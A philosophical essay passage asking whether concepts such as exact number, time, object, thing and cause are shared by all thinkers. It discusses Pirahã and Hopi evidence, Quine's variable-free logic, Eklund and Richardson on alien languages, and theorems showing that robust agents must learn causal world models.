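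Success at matching is weak evidence that someone has the concept EXACT NUMBER. If a row of nuts stays in view, a person can match it by putting down one nut for each nut in the row, without thinking about how many there are. Baboons may be able to do something similar. In *One-to-one correspondence without language*, three baboons followed food going into and out of cups, one piece at a time. They chose correctly in 65 per cent of addition trials and 68 per cent of subtraction trials, which was better than chance, although one of the three did no better than guessing. A harder test would be to scatter one of two matched rows and ask whether they still match, then add a nut to one of them and ask again. Someone who answered correctly for large collections would understand more than how to pair things off.

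Evidence from other groups is mixed. Children in northern Australia who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for high exact numbers, did as well on exact-number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. They relied on spatial arrangement, while the Melbourne children used language. But the Tsimane', another Amazonian group, could match collections exactly only up to the number they could count to.

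Reports of missing number words can also be wrong. Earlier writers said that the Awetý language of Brazil had only five or ten number terms, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026) found a shared system of twenty. People who lack number words can get them when they need them. Most Pano languages of Amazonia have no well-established number words above two, but *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that their speakers have recently made up new expressions and borrowed Spanish numerals under economic pressure.

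The Pirahã studies probably don't prove that any adult lacks EXACT NUMBER, but they show that adults can live full lives while making little use of it, and nobody doubts that these adults think. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* goes further and treats exact number as a cultural invention that people have to learn, less fundamental than the categories of space, object and action.

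### Did the Hopi lack time?

TIME seems harder to do without than EXACT NUMBER, but in work that set off a debate in the 1940s, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote that the Hopi of Arizona had "no general notion or intuition of time as a smooth flowing continuum". He also said that their language had no words or grammatical forms that referred directly to what English speakers call time.

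The linguist Ekkehart Malotki spent four years studying how Hopi speakers talk about space and time. His book *Hopi Time* (1983) documents a great many expressions for time, including those for days, parts of the day, months and seasons. This is strong evidence against Whorf's claims about the language. Some of his defenders reply that he never denied that the Hopi think about time, and meant only that they don't think of it as Europeans do, as a kind of stuff that people can divide and count.

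Even if Whorf's defenders are right that the Hopi do not think of time as a smooth flow, the Hopi would not be a counterexample to Kant. Kant's argument concerns a thinker who can tell which of two events came first, and a person can do that without thinking of time as a smooth flow. Hopi speakers do it whenever they say that one thing happened the day before another.

### Wierzbicka's list

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has looked for universal concepts by defining words in terms of simpler ones until she reaches meanings that nothing simpler can define. She and her colleagues now list about 65 of these, which they call semantic primes, and claim that every language can express each of them. The list includes SOMETHING, THE SAME, ONE, TWO, PLACE, TIME, BECAUSE, I, KNOW, WANT, TRUE and NOT.

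Most of the concepts philosophers usually propose as indispensable have a rough counterpart on the list. SOMETHING is broader than OBJECT, since a noise can be something without being an object. The list includes GOOD and BAD but not OUGHT. If the list is correct, it is better evidence for shared concepts than the infant studies are, because speakers freely combine these meanings with others.

Critics doubt that Wierzbicka's list of primes is correct. Her first list, in 1972, had only 14 items, and she and her colleagues have studied in detail only a small fraction of the world's languages. If the Pirahã have no number words, their language is a problem for ONE and TWO. Defenders can say that a Pirahã word has two meanings, "a small amount" and "one", and that the second is the prime. This could be true, since words often have several meanings. But if defenders can always find a second meaning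 when a language seems to lack a prime, no language could count against the list. To avoid this, they would need independent evidence of the two meanings, such as a sentence that speakers accept on one meaning and reject on the other.

### Ancestry, environment or thought itself

Suppose every human has OBJECT. People may have it because they inherited it from common ancestors, because they all live among solid things that hold together, or because nothing could think without it. An artificial agent has no human ancestors, so if ancestry is the whole explanation, we have no reason to expect the agent to have the concept. If the environment explains it, an agent that moves around a kitchen might well develop OBJECT, while one that trades shares might not. Only the third explanation, that thought itself requires OBJECT, implies that every thinking agent must have it.

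These explanations can overlap. Humans may be born ready to track objects because doing so helped their ancestors survive among solid things. Kinzler and Spelke say that the principles of core knowledge are accurate at the scale where humans and other animals live, but fail for very small and very large things. Physicists make extremely precise predictions about particles that have no mass and don't move along continuous paths. So people can learn to reason about things that break the rules of the object system, although physicists presumably still use the concept OBJECT in everyday life.

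Comparisons with animals could help to separate the effects of ancestry from those of environment. Newly hatched chicks can perceive partly hidden objects before they have any visual experience, so they don't have to learn how. Birds and mammals may have inherited this ability from a common ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago, or each may have evolved it separately because both live among solid things. *Are prime numbers special?* attributes abilities that chicks and infants share to evolutionary convergence, which would favour the environment, but it also calls the core systems ancient, which fits inheritance better. An octopus would be a better test, because its last common ancestor with humans probably had a very simple nervous system.

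Artificial agents would allow a more direct test, because researchers can change their surroundings. Suppose researchers train many agents in a simulated world of solid bodies, without human text or any built-in representation of objects. If the agents regularly develop the concept OBJECT, human ancestry isn't needed to explain it. The researchers could then train the same kinds of agent in a world where things constantly merge, split and vanish. If those agents did well without OBJECT, and could still recombine their representations in new ways, that would suggest that the concept comes from the environment. If they developed OBJECT even there, that would be some evidence that thought requires it. It wouldn't be proof, because the designers might have unknowingly favoured the concept, and an agent that nobody has built yet might do without it.

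## Languages without objects, names or predicates

An agent that did well in a world where things constantly merged and vanished would need a way to represent that world without dividing it into objects. Philosophers have designed languages to try to find out what this could be like. They often start from feature-placing sentences, such as "it is raining", which report a feature without ascribing it to any object. Strawson noticed that people could in principle talk about much else in the same way, saying "it is catting" instead of "there is a cat".

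But Turner (2009) points out in *Ontological Nihilism* that "it is raining in Austin" may ascribe something to a thing, namely Austin. If so, the feature-mapper ascribes redness to square 9. The square is then a thing in the logician's wider sense, which covers whatever one can say something about, even though it isn't an object in the sense of OBJECT. Turner sets this worry aside and asks whether a language could do without things even in the wider sense.

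Nouns are fairly easy to give up. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius", one language has no word for the moon, only a verb meaning roughly "to moonate". Its speakers express "the moon rose above the river" as something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who believed that the world consists fundamentally of processes, thought that a language much like this one would describe it most faithfully. But Eklund observes in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* that Borges's language relies on verbs, which are as familiar as nouns.

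Combining features is harder. "It is redding and it is rounding" is true in a room with a red cushion and a round white plate, so it doesn't mean that anything is both red and round. Neither does "it is redding and rounding", because "it" stands for nothing that could have both features. The feature-mapper can record both features at the same square, but a language without squares needs another solution. A logic that Quine designed to eliminate variables provides one.

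### Quine's logic without variables

Standard logic turns "some dog barks" into "there is an *x* such that *x* is a dog and *x* barks". The variable *x* works like a pronoun, showing that the thing that barks is the thing that is a dog. In papers published in 1960 and 1971, Quine described a logic that does this without variables. He already had a way to eliminate names by turning them into verbs. "Fido barks" becomes "exactly one thing Fidoizes, and it barks", where Fidoizing is something only Fido does.

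A predicate has gaps for things to fill. "Barks" has one, and "chases" has two, for the chaser and the chased. Quine combined predicates using operators called predicate functors. In Turner's version, & joins two predicates into one, so "dog & barks" applies to whatever is a dog and barks. The operator ∆ turns this predicate into the sentence ∆(dog & barks), which means something like "it is barking-dogging" and translates "some dog barks". This differs from asserting ∆(dog) and ∆(barks) separately, since both would be true if the only dog was asleep and a seal was barking. The operator ∼ means "not", so ∼∆(dog & barks) translates "no dog barks".

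A sentence with a relation, such as "every cat is chased by some dog", needs two more operators, because the gaps have to line up:

- Inv swaps the two gaps of a predicate. It turns "chases" into "is chased by", so that the chased animal comes first.
- Pad adds an idle gap at the front. "Dog" has only one gap, and & matches first gaps with first gaps, so "dog" would otherwise apply to the animal being chased. Pad moves its real gap into second place, where the chaser now is.

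When ∆ applies to a predicate with two gaps, it fills only the last one, so ∆(chases) is the predicate "chases something", which is not yet a sentence. The translation builds up as follows.

| Expression | What it applies to, or says |
|---|---|
| Inv(chases) | a pair whose second member chases the first |
| Pad(dog) | a pair whose second member is a dog |
| Inv(chases) & Pad(dog) | a pair whose second member is a dog that chases the first |
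| ∆(Inv(chases) & Pad(dog)) | anything that some dog chases |
| cat & ∼∆(Inv(chases) & Pad(dog)) | any cat that no dog chases |
| ∼∆(cat & ∼∆(Inv(chases) & Pad(dog))) | there is no cat that no dog chases, so every cat is chased by some dog |

For predicates with three or more gaps, the language needs two kinds of inversion, one that swaps neighbouring gaps and one that moves a gap from one end to the other, which brings the total to six operators. These operators and a predicate for identity are enough to translate every sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". The translation preserves which sentences follow from which, so a thinker could also reason in the new language.

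The table explains the operators by talking about animals and pairs of animals, which may seem to presuppose the objects the language is meant to do without. Turner (2018) replies in *On Doing Without Ontology* that such explanations only help people who already believe in objects. Someone who thought in the language would take the operators as basic.

### Is it the same language in disguise?

An agent that thought in Quine's logic would seem to have no concept of a thing. The disguise objection is that the agent does have the concept and the notation only hides this.

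Turner argues for the objection with a story about Eustace, who denies that anything is blue. He says that the sky is "eulb" and that purple is a mixture of red and eulb. His listeners will soon conclude that "eulb" is his word for blue. Turner draws a general principle from the case. Suppose two languages are alike except for one word in each, and their speakers would use those two words in exactly the same circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. Then the two words mean the same, at least in the sense that they apply to the same things in every possible situation.

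Turner then applies the principle to Quine's logic. Inv and Pad only keep track of which gap goes with which, and variables could do that just as well. With variables in their place, the language differs from standard logic only in having ∆ instead of "there is". An ontological nihilist, who believes that there are no things at all, hopes to use ∆ to capture whatever is right in what other people say with "there is". So he will use ∆ exactly where they use "there is". By Turner's principle, ∆ then means "there is", so the nihilist is still talking about things.

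The sentence about cats and dogs makes this conclusion plausible. The sentence means that every cat is chased, which is hard to make sense of unless there is already a fact about how the world divides into cats.

The argument doesn't apply to every feature-placing language. Turner allows that a tribe whose predicates all had one gap might say "it is catting" without meaning that there is a cat. Whether they meant that would depend on how they would extend their language if they began to talk about relations. They might do it in Quine's way, or in some other way that doesn't involve things. So a record of everything the tribe had ever said might not show whether they had the concept of a thing.

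A critic could accept that ∆ and "there is" mean the same thing and draw the opposite conclusion, that "there is" never implied that the world contains things. This would help the nihilist, but it wouldn't show that an agent could think without SOMETHING, the concept people express with "there is". An agent that used ∆ in the same way would have that concept too, even if it had no names or variables.

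### Dasgupta's argument against individuals

Shamik Dasgupta has given a reason to keep looking for a language that can describe the world without mentioning individual things. He argues, in Turner's summary, that science has no need for individuals. Suppose the robot's room contains a red ball that rolls and a blue ball that stays still. Now imagine that each ball had always had the colour, position and history that the other actually has. No experiment could detect the difference, and no scientific explanation would include it. Physicists gave up absolute velocity, or speed relative to space itself, because it explained nothing, and Dasgupta thinks we should give up individuals for the same reason.

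In Dasgupta's case, only the individuals change places, and the whole pattern of what happens stays the same. In the earlier case, two red balls meet and either bounce or slip past each other. Those possibilities involve different paths, so they differ in pattern.

Dasgupta's view, generalism, allows for individuals such as balls, as long as the facts about them depend on more basic facts about properties and relations. In *Quality and Quantifiers*, Russell (2017) argues that generalists should also hold that talk of what objects there are is not the clearest way to represent the world. If that is right, an agent with no concept of an individual might miss nothing fundamental. But people could still need the concept in order to think, even if it matches nothing fundamental.

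Anyone who agrees with Dasgupta must still find a way to describe the pattern without mentioning what fills it. One option is to let ∆ turn a predicate with any number of gaps directly into a sentence, so that ∆(chases) means that chasing is going on. ∆ would then no longer work like "there is", so Turner's principle gives no reason to think that the two mean the same. But this language has no translation for "every cat is chased by some dog". Each more complicated combination of "every" and "some" would need a new operator, and there are infinitely many such combinations.

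Turner once thought that this was enough to reject the option, but by 2018 he was less sure. Instead of translating ordinary sentences one by one, the nihilist might describe the whole world in a single enormous sentence and use it to explain why there seem to be cats and dogs. Even if this works as a description of the world, it would not suit an agent, which would have to think about everything in order to think about one cat.

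A more drastic option is to give up structure inside sentences. The letter P could stand for the fact that people report as "exactly two electrons orbit a proton", and Q for the fact they report as "some electrons orbit a proton". Turner objects that this language needs a new basic symbol for each of indefinitely many facts, and that nothing in it explains why Q must be true whenever P is. Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, suggests that God might nevertheless use such a language, with one simple sentence for each class of possible worlds, and that the language might reflect the world better than structured ones do. An agent that thought in this language would have no concepts by the standard of Evans's generality constraint, because its thoughts would have no parts to recombine.

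### What makes a language alien

Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024) begins with an explorer who has returned from a distant planet. The people there have successful science, but their words don't fit any category of human grammar, such as noun, verb or adjective. Some of them have learned when to say particular sentences of the explorer's language. They find it incredible that those sentences could be true, because the world would then have to contain objects with properties.

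Eklund calls one language alien relative to another if the first has additional kinds of meaning or additional ways to combine them. First-order logic is alien relative to propositional logic, which has only letters for whole sentences and connectives such as "and" and "not". A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language, including Western natural languages and the well-known languages of logic. It is thoroughly alien if its sentences consist of unfamiliar kinds of expression *instead of* familiar ones.

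By this definition, Quine's logic doesn't seem to be alien, because it only takes things away from a familiar language. But Eklund adds that a predicate may by its nature need a name or variable to complete it. In that case, the expressions that Quine's operators combine aren't really predicates, and the language could be thoroughly alien.

An unusual grammar doesn't guarantee a new kind of meaning. In a "flat" language, every word belongs to the same category, so a sentence might be "Socrates Plato" or "mortal senile wise". But "Socrates Plato" could mean that Socrates stands in some particular relation to Plato, and "mortal senile wise" that something is mortal, senile and wise. English can express both. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's *Alien Structure*, mentions other candidates, including languages in which the single word "milk" can be a whole sentence, and human languages that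 reportedly don't distinguish nouns from verbs. These differences don't guarantee a new kind of meaning either. Eklund thinks even maps may have the same kind of content as sentences.

Mahant argues that if very different grammars can express the same kind of content, then the same grammar might express different kinds, and a being could speak perfect English and mean something alien by it. Eklund considers several ways to tell the difference, one of which is to look at how the speaker thinks. If someone who hears "Socrates Plato" understands it by forming the ordinary thought that Socrates is related to Plato, only the language's grammar is alien. If her thought itself consists of two parts of the same kind, the content is alien too. Eklund isn't sure that he accepts this approach, but it gives investigators something to look for in an artificial agent, whose internal workings they can examine.

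### Would it be a miracle?

Eklund admits that it is hard to prove by example that alien languages exist. If he explains an alien sentence in English, a critic can say that it was English in disguise. If he explains it in the alien language, the critic can ask whether the symbols mean anything. He therefore relies on a more general argument, that it would be a miracle if the languages people happen to find familiar included every possible kind.

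Eklund's argument is a good reason not to assume that the familiar kinds of meaning are enough for everything a language could say, but they might be, however unlikely that seems. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and these turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Nobody has proved anything like this about meaning.

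Some philosophers have made claims that would rule out many alien languages. Davidson wrote that no one can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, and Peter Hanks traces the truth conditions of propositions to acts of predication. Eklund, in *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, replies that their evidence comes from actual human sentences and thoughts. Even if all of these involve predication, we would need a further argument to show that every possible sentence does.

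Eklund also has a method for inventing languages that are at least somewhat alien. He takes a false theory of how familiar words work and asks what kind of language it would be true of. Frege, for example, held that a predicate such as "is a horse" stands for a sort of entity that no name or description can pick out. Most philosophers reject this, because "the thing that 'is a horse' stands for" seems to pick it out. But the predicates of some other language might work as Frege said. Eklund concedes that this example runs into trouble, because an English speaker seems able to pick out what a predicate in that language stands for by saying "the thing that their word stands for".

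Eklund has another example that doesn't depend on Frege. In familiar sentences, the name and the predicate have different jobs. "Socrates" refers to someone, and "is wise" is true *of* him. Eklund imagines a language in which both words have the same job, and each is true *with* the other. A sceptic will say that this is still predication, with "being true with" as a relation that the sentence ascribes to two things. Eklund grants that this is the natural interpretation, but asks why it must be the best one. His question has no obvious answer. But as long as "true with" is explained only as resembling "true of" without the asymmetry, it is hard to tell whether he has described a new kind of meaning or only introduced a name for one.

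Eklund can discuss alien structure in English because he distinguishes describing it from presenting it. An English speaker can describe it by saying that angels have terms that stand for something other than objects. To present it, a sentence must represent it truly or *perspicuously*, meaning that the sentence's structure matches the structure of what it represents. "There are no dinosaurs" and "the number of dinosaurs is zero" seem to be true for the same reason, but someone who doubts that numbers are things will find only the first perspicuous. In Eklund's view, only an alien language could present alien structure.

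### Richardson's argument from borrowed words

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that human languages can present alien structure too. He imagines listening to angels, one of whom uses the term "flurg". He then introduces a word of his own: let F refer to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg", if it refers to anything. People often name things this way. A detective can call a burglar "Pete" before she has any idea who he is. Richardson calls the strategy piggybacking, and develops it from a version by Hofweber, who also wrote about inescapable concepts. It gives him a short argument:

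1. If familiar languages can present alien structure, there is no such thing as alien structure.
2. Piggybacking allows familiar languages to present alien structure.
3. Therefore, there is no such thing as alien structure.

Premise 1 follows from Eklund's definition, so the dispute is about premise 2. Eklund had already answered the simple version by arguing that even if F refers to the same thing as "flurg", it doesn't represent that thing in the same way. Richardson replies that people could copy the angels in any clear sense of "the same way", unless that sense concerns what goes on in the speakers' minds.

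He first considers the visible parts of the words. "Socrates is wise" seems to display an object and a property, while the letter A, used as a code for the same sentence, doesn't. But people could agree that the crossbar of the A stands for Socrates, the rest of the letter for being wise, and the join between them for the fact that he is wise, and the A would then display the structure as well as the sentence does. In the same way, people could match the parts of a borrowed word to the parts of the angels' word. This seems right, so the marks themselves give the angels no advantage.

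Perspicuity may depend instead on logical form, which is the structure of a sentence's meaning rather than its spelling. Richardson therefore makes a bolder stipulation, that F has the same logical form as the angels' term, if that term has one. Because someone might object that this makes F an alien word in an English sentence, he also offers a weaker version, in which F need only preserve whatever aspect of the logical form makes the angels' term perspicuous. He accepts that people may never be able to do this in practice, but says it is unclear what would make it impossible in principle.

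This is the weakest step, as an example with two familiar languages shows. Suppose Ben knows only propositional logic, so that first-order logic is alien relative to his language. He hears "every cat is chased by some dog" and says, "Let R have the same logical form as that." He also has the letter S, which stands for "Felix is a cat". Anyone who understands the two English sentences can infer that some dog chases Felix. Ben can't infer this from R and S, because his rules treat each letter as a whole, with no parts that R and S could share. He could draw the inference if he added rules for dividing R and S into parts, with "cat" in both, but he would then have begun to learn first-order logic.

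Eklund never denied that people might learn an alien language. So Ben's stipulation either fails, or it succeeds by adding alien resources to his language, and neither outcome counts against Eklund's view. The weaker version has the same problem, because the relevant aspect of logical form is that the two sentences share a part.

Richardson could answer that R has the right form even though Ben can't use it. Similarly, a patient can refer to a disease by a name she picked up from her doctor, even if she couldn't tell it from other diseases. This is convincing for reference but less so for logical form, which depends largely on how an expression combines with others in the same language.

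### Direct understanding

Richardson's argument may not defeat Eklund's definition, but his alternative is still useful. He distinguishes two kinds of understanding. A person understands a sentence *indirectly* if she knows that it means such and such, and *directly* if she has the thought it expresses when she hears it, as English speakers normally do with "the cat is on the mat". Ben knows that R means whatever the English sentence means, so his understanding is indirect. Richardson thinks that people could understand an alien language indirectly and still be unable to think what its speakers think.

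He therefore calls a language alien if directly understanding all of it requires mental abilities that people don't use to understand familiar languages directly, or requires using familiar abilities in fundamentally different ways. His main example is a language that a listener can understand directly only by forming mental images. If familiar languages don't require imagery, this one is alien, even though people can form images and might learn to speak it.

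Quine's logic is another possible case. Richardson suggests that feature-placing languages may stretch the human ability to predicate beyond its normal capacity. Most people have to translate the formula in the last line of the table back into a sentence about cats before they can understand it. If Turner is right, the formula and the English sentence have the same content, but these readers still don't understand the formula directly. A different kind of mind might understand the formula directly and have to translate the English sentence into it.

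Richardson similarly defines alien structure as any feature of reality that a thinker can represent only with abilities that familiar languages don't require. People might be able to represent some of these features, for example through imagery. Others might be what Hofweber calls ineffable. A fact is ineffable for people if they cannot, even in principle, represent it in concepts. The number of leaves that fell in a certain forest one day ten thousand years ago is unknowable but not ineffable, because people can say what kind of fact it is. Ineffability is relative to the thinker. A cat can't represent the fact that a mortgage payment is late, and some facts may be equally beyond people. Richardson can allow for such facts even though he thinks people can invent a word for anything, because a word can get its meaning from other speakers or from causal links to the world, and a thought may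 not be able to.

One difficulty with the cognitive definition is that it counts a language as alien even if nothing new can be said in it. For example, a language might be designed for giving directions so that listeners had to picture the route to understand it, even though every sentence had an exact English translation. Eklund wouldn't call that language alien. The definition also assumes that a language determines which abilities its speakers must use, which Richardson admits is open to dispute. Some people who report having no mental imagery speak English as well as anyone, so English doesn't seem to require imagery. It is less clear how anyone could show that another language does.

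### An agent with different abilities

Suppose warehouse robots have developed their own signals, which nobody has managed to match to words. By Turner's principle, one of these signals would mean "there is" if the robots used it exactly where people would say "there is" and would go on doing so in new situations, however strange the rest of the system looked. The robots would then have the concept of a thing in the logician's wide sense. They might still lack the concept OBJECT, since the things could all be places.

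Eklund would expect more variety. Many linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think that people learn language using innate abilities specific to language, whereas today's AI systems learn it with general-purpose methods. Eklund argues that if this is right, there is no reason to assume that a language such a system developed for itself would have the structure of a human one. It still might, because general-purpose methods might arrive at names and predicates if these are useful enough. If the robots' language were alien, English could describe its structure but not present it. The investigator might still learn the language, as Eklund's explorer did.

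If Richardson is right, the warehouse staff could invent words for whatever the robots signal about and use them to say true things. Their ability to think what the robots think would depend on human psychology. People may have the necessary abilities but never have used them for language. If people lack those abilities, the staff would be in Ben's position, able to repeat a signal at the right moment but unable to work out what follows from it. The robots might be in the same position with the word "ball" if English requires abilities they lack.

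## Whether a capable agent could do without the concept of cause

Kant thought that a creature without the concept CAUSE could not tell a change in the world from a shift in its own attention. Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1913) that the most advanced sciences get by without the concept. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly supposed it did no harm.

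Russell rejected the principle "same cause, same effect". Suppose someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, but an earthquake strikes before the ticket comes out. The penny alone was not enough to produce a ticket, so a full statement of the cause must include the surroundings. But the more of the surroundings it includes, the less likely that cause is to recur, and a law about what follows it becomes useless. Astronomers instead use equations that take the positions of the planets at two times and give their positions at any other time. These equations determine the past from the future as well as the future from the past, so Russell saw nothing in them to call a cause or an effect. He did accept that rough regularities, such as stones breaking windows, are useful in daily life and in the early stages of a science.

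If Russell was right, an agent that only forecast eclipses wouldn't need CAUSE, but most agents also have to decide what to do.

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed with Russell that causal laws don't follow from laws of association, which describe only how often things occur together. But she argued that people still need them, because only causal laws can explain the difference between strategies that work and strategies that don't. For example, an insurance company wrote to her that its customers live longer, on average, than those of ordinary commercial insurers, but that buying a policy wouldn't lengthen her life. Similarly, French canal builders discovered that spraying oil on swamps stops malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets does not.

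A cause can be associated with a lower rate of its effect. Smoking causes heart disease, but if most smokers also exercised, and exercise protected the heart more than smoking harmed it, smokers might have less heart disease than other people. Only a comparison of smokers with non-smokers who exercised equally would reveal the harm. Cartwright proposed that a cause raises the probability of its effect whenever all the other causes of that effect are held fixed. Because this condition itself refers to causes, it doesn't reduce causation to association.

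Many philosophers now accept part of each side's view. According to PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism*, neo-Russellians hold that causation is real but absent from fundamental physics. If so, an agent that acts on things much larger than particles might need CAUSE even if a complete physics did not mention it.

### A lamp and a warm room

Suppose we check a room and the red lamp on its wall at a hundred typical moments. The room is warm with the lamp on in 45, cold with the lamp off in 45, warm with the lamp off in 5, and cold with the lamp on in 5. The lamp may be a heater that warms the room, or an indicator that lights up when the room is warm. Either would produce these frequencies, so watching alone would not reveal which it is.

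A robot that wants to be warm can also switch the lamp on itself.

| | Room warm when the lamp happens to be on | Room warm after the robot switches the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is a heater | 90% | 90% |
| The lamp is an indicator | 90% | 50% |

X is 1 when the room is warm, and Y is 1 when the lamp is on. The left column gives P(X=1 | Y=1), the probability of warmth given that the lamp is on. The right column gives the probability of warmth after someone has *set* the lamp to on, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(X=1 | do(Y=1)). Setting a variable this way is called an intervention.

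Suppose the robot gains 100 points if the room is warm and loses 10 for flipping the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 50 points. If it flips the switch, it can expect 80 points when the lamp is a heater, but only 40 when the lamp is an indicator. A robot that knows only the frequencies has no way to choose well. It could find out by flipping the switch at random moments and recording what happens, but it would then have learned how flipping the switch affects the room, as well as how often warmth and light occur together when it doesn't intervene.

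### What Richens and Everitt proved

A causal model represents which variables affect which, in enough detail to predict the result of changing one of them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent must learn such a model to cope with changed conditions. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. To assess those patients well without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

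In the theorem, an agent makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on some variables in its environment. The agent faces many altered versions of the environment. In each, someone has fixed a variable at some value or transformed it by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, or has chosen among such changes at random. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. A regret bound is a limit on regret that holds in every altered environment.

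Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, and that no single way of deciding is best in every environment. They then prove that anyone who knows the list of variables, the payoffs and the agent's decisions under all these changes can reconstruct the true causal model of everything that influences the payoff. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average.

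The main step of the proof can be adapted to the lamp. The robot now cannot see the lamp or the room and must bet on whether the room is warm. A correct bet on "warm" earns 11 points and a correct bet on "cold" earns 9, so the robot should bet on "warm" whenever the chance of warmth is above 45 per cent. If engineers tell it that they have switched the lamp on, its bet shows only whether the chance of warmth is then above or below 45 per cent.

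To get an exact figure, the engineers announce a gamble. With probability *q* they will switch the lamp on, and otherwise they will chill the room. The robot bets on "cold" when *q* is small and changes to "warm" once *q* is high enough. If *p* is the chance of warmth after someone switches the lamp on, the overall chance of warmth is *q* × *p*, so a robot with no regret changes its bet when *q* × *p* = 0.45. If it changes at *q* = 0.5, then *p* is 0.9 and the lamp is a heater, but if it changes at *q* = 0.9, then *p* is 0.5 and the lamp has no effect.

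The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back through their causes, using gambles like this one to find one unknown probability at a time. A variable is a direct cause of another if changing it while all the rest stay fixed changes the other's probabilities. An agent with a little regret may change its bet slightly too early or too late. The reconstructed model is then slightly wrong and may leave out weak causal links. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions.

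The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what people call acting, including flipping the switch. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result without that assumption, so their result covers robots that handle tools and transform products. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that another assumption is harder to accept. The theorem's agent is told what has changed, whereas real agents have to discover it through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

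### Many goals instead of many changes

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for an agent that must do many different things in a world whose workings never change. The agent sees the whole state of its environment and receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps is the goal's depth. They recover a table of the probabilities of each possible next state for every state and action.

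The method relies on either-or goals. Before flipping a switch fifty times, the agent might have to commit to one of two outcomes: the room warms at most *k* times, or it warms more than *k* times. If a competent agent changes its choice when *k* is around 45, the switch warms the room about 90 per cent of the time.

Let *n* be the greatest depth the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition whose true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered figure is at most

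√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the switch, with *P* = 0.9, a perfect agent with a depth of 51 gives a figure within 6 percentage points of the truth. So does an agent with a depth of 201 that succeeds only a quarter as often as it could. Even agents that usually fail at long tasks therefore need accurate information. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked well on average for agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

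These probabilities describe the results of the agent's actions, but they may leave out how those results are related to each other. If warmth and light always appear in the same time step, an agent can know that flipping the switch produces both without knowing whether the light causes the warmth. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs strictly less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments.

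*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work to agents that sometimes choose at random and do well only on average. When an agent sees only part of its environment, low regret requires it to remember differences in its past that matter to its tasks, but no longer reveals the environment's hidden workings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers such agents.

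Nayebi also proves that even perfect information about the results of actions doesn't, in general, settle what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. For example, two buildings could each have a room that is warm half the time, whether or not anyone flips a switch. In the first, the switch is disconnected and the heating comes on at random. In the second, flipping the switch reverses whatever the heating would otherwise have done. If someone flips the switch and the room is warm, then without the flip it would still have been warm in the first building but cold in the second. A robot whose only goal is to be warm has no reason to distinguish between the buildings, but people use CAUSE to decide whether this flip warmed this room. An agent could be very capable and lack that part of the concept.

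### From information to a concept

Suppose the betting robot works from a printed table that lists the best bet for each thing the engineers might do. We could work out from its bets that the lamp is a heater, but this wouldn't show that the robot has the concept of cause. We can also work out the phases of the moon from a tide table, and nobody thinks that a tide table has the concept MOON.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* makes the same kind of objection. It takes having a world model to mean thinking by consulting an internal part that stands for the world, whereas the theorem concerns only the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a famous theorem about choice shows that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts *as if* maximising a numerical utility, but not that the person calculates with such numbers. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying that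 their result doesn't establish that the agent uses the recovered model to plan, or what the agent knows.

A defender could answer that the printed table is unrealistic. With twenty on-off variables, the engineers can leave each one alone, force it on, force it off or reverse it, which gives over a trillion combinations even before they start choosing among them at random. If no variable has more than two direct causes, a causal model needs at most 80 probabilities to cover them all. So an agent of realistic size that coped with every combination would have to store the information compactly. This seems a good reason to expect something like a causal model inside it, though it isn't part of the theorem.

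Even a compact causal model may not amount to the concept CAUSE. The agent might have an exact simulation of the room, built from equations of the sort Russell admired. To choose an action, it changes the switch in the simulation, leaves everything else at that moment as it is, and runs the simulation forward. Nothing in the equations stands for causing, and they would run equally well backwards. The difference between cause and effect lies in how the agent uses them, by changing the present and then working out the future. This is a large part of having CAUSE on the ability account of concepts, but on the inner-symbol account the agent may not have the concept at all.

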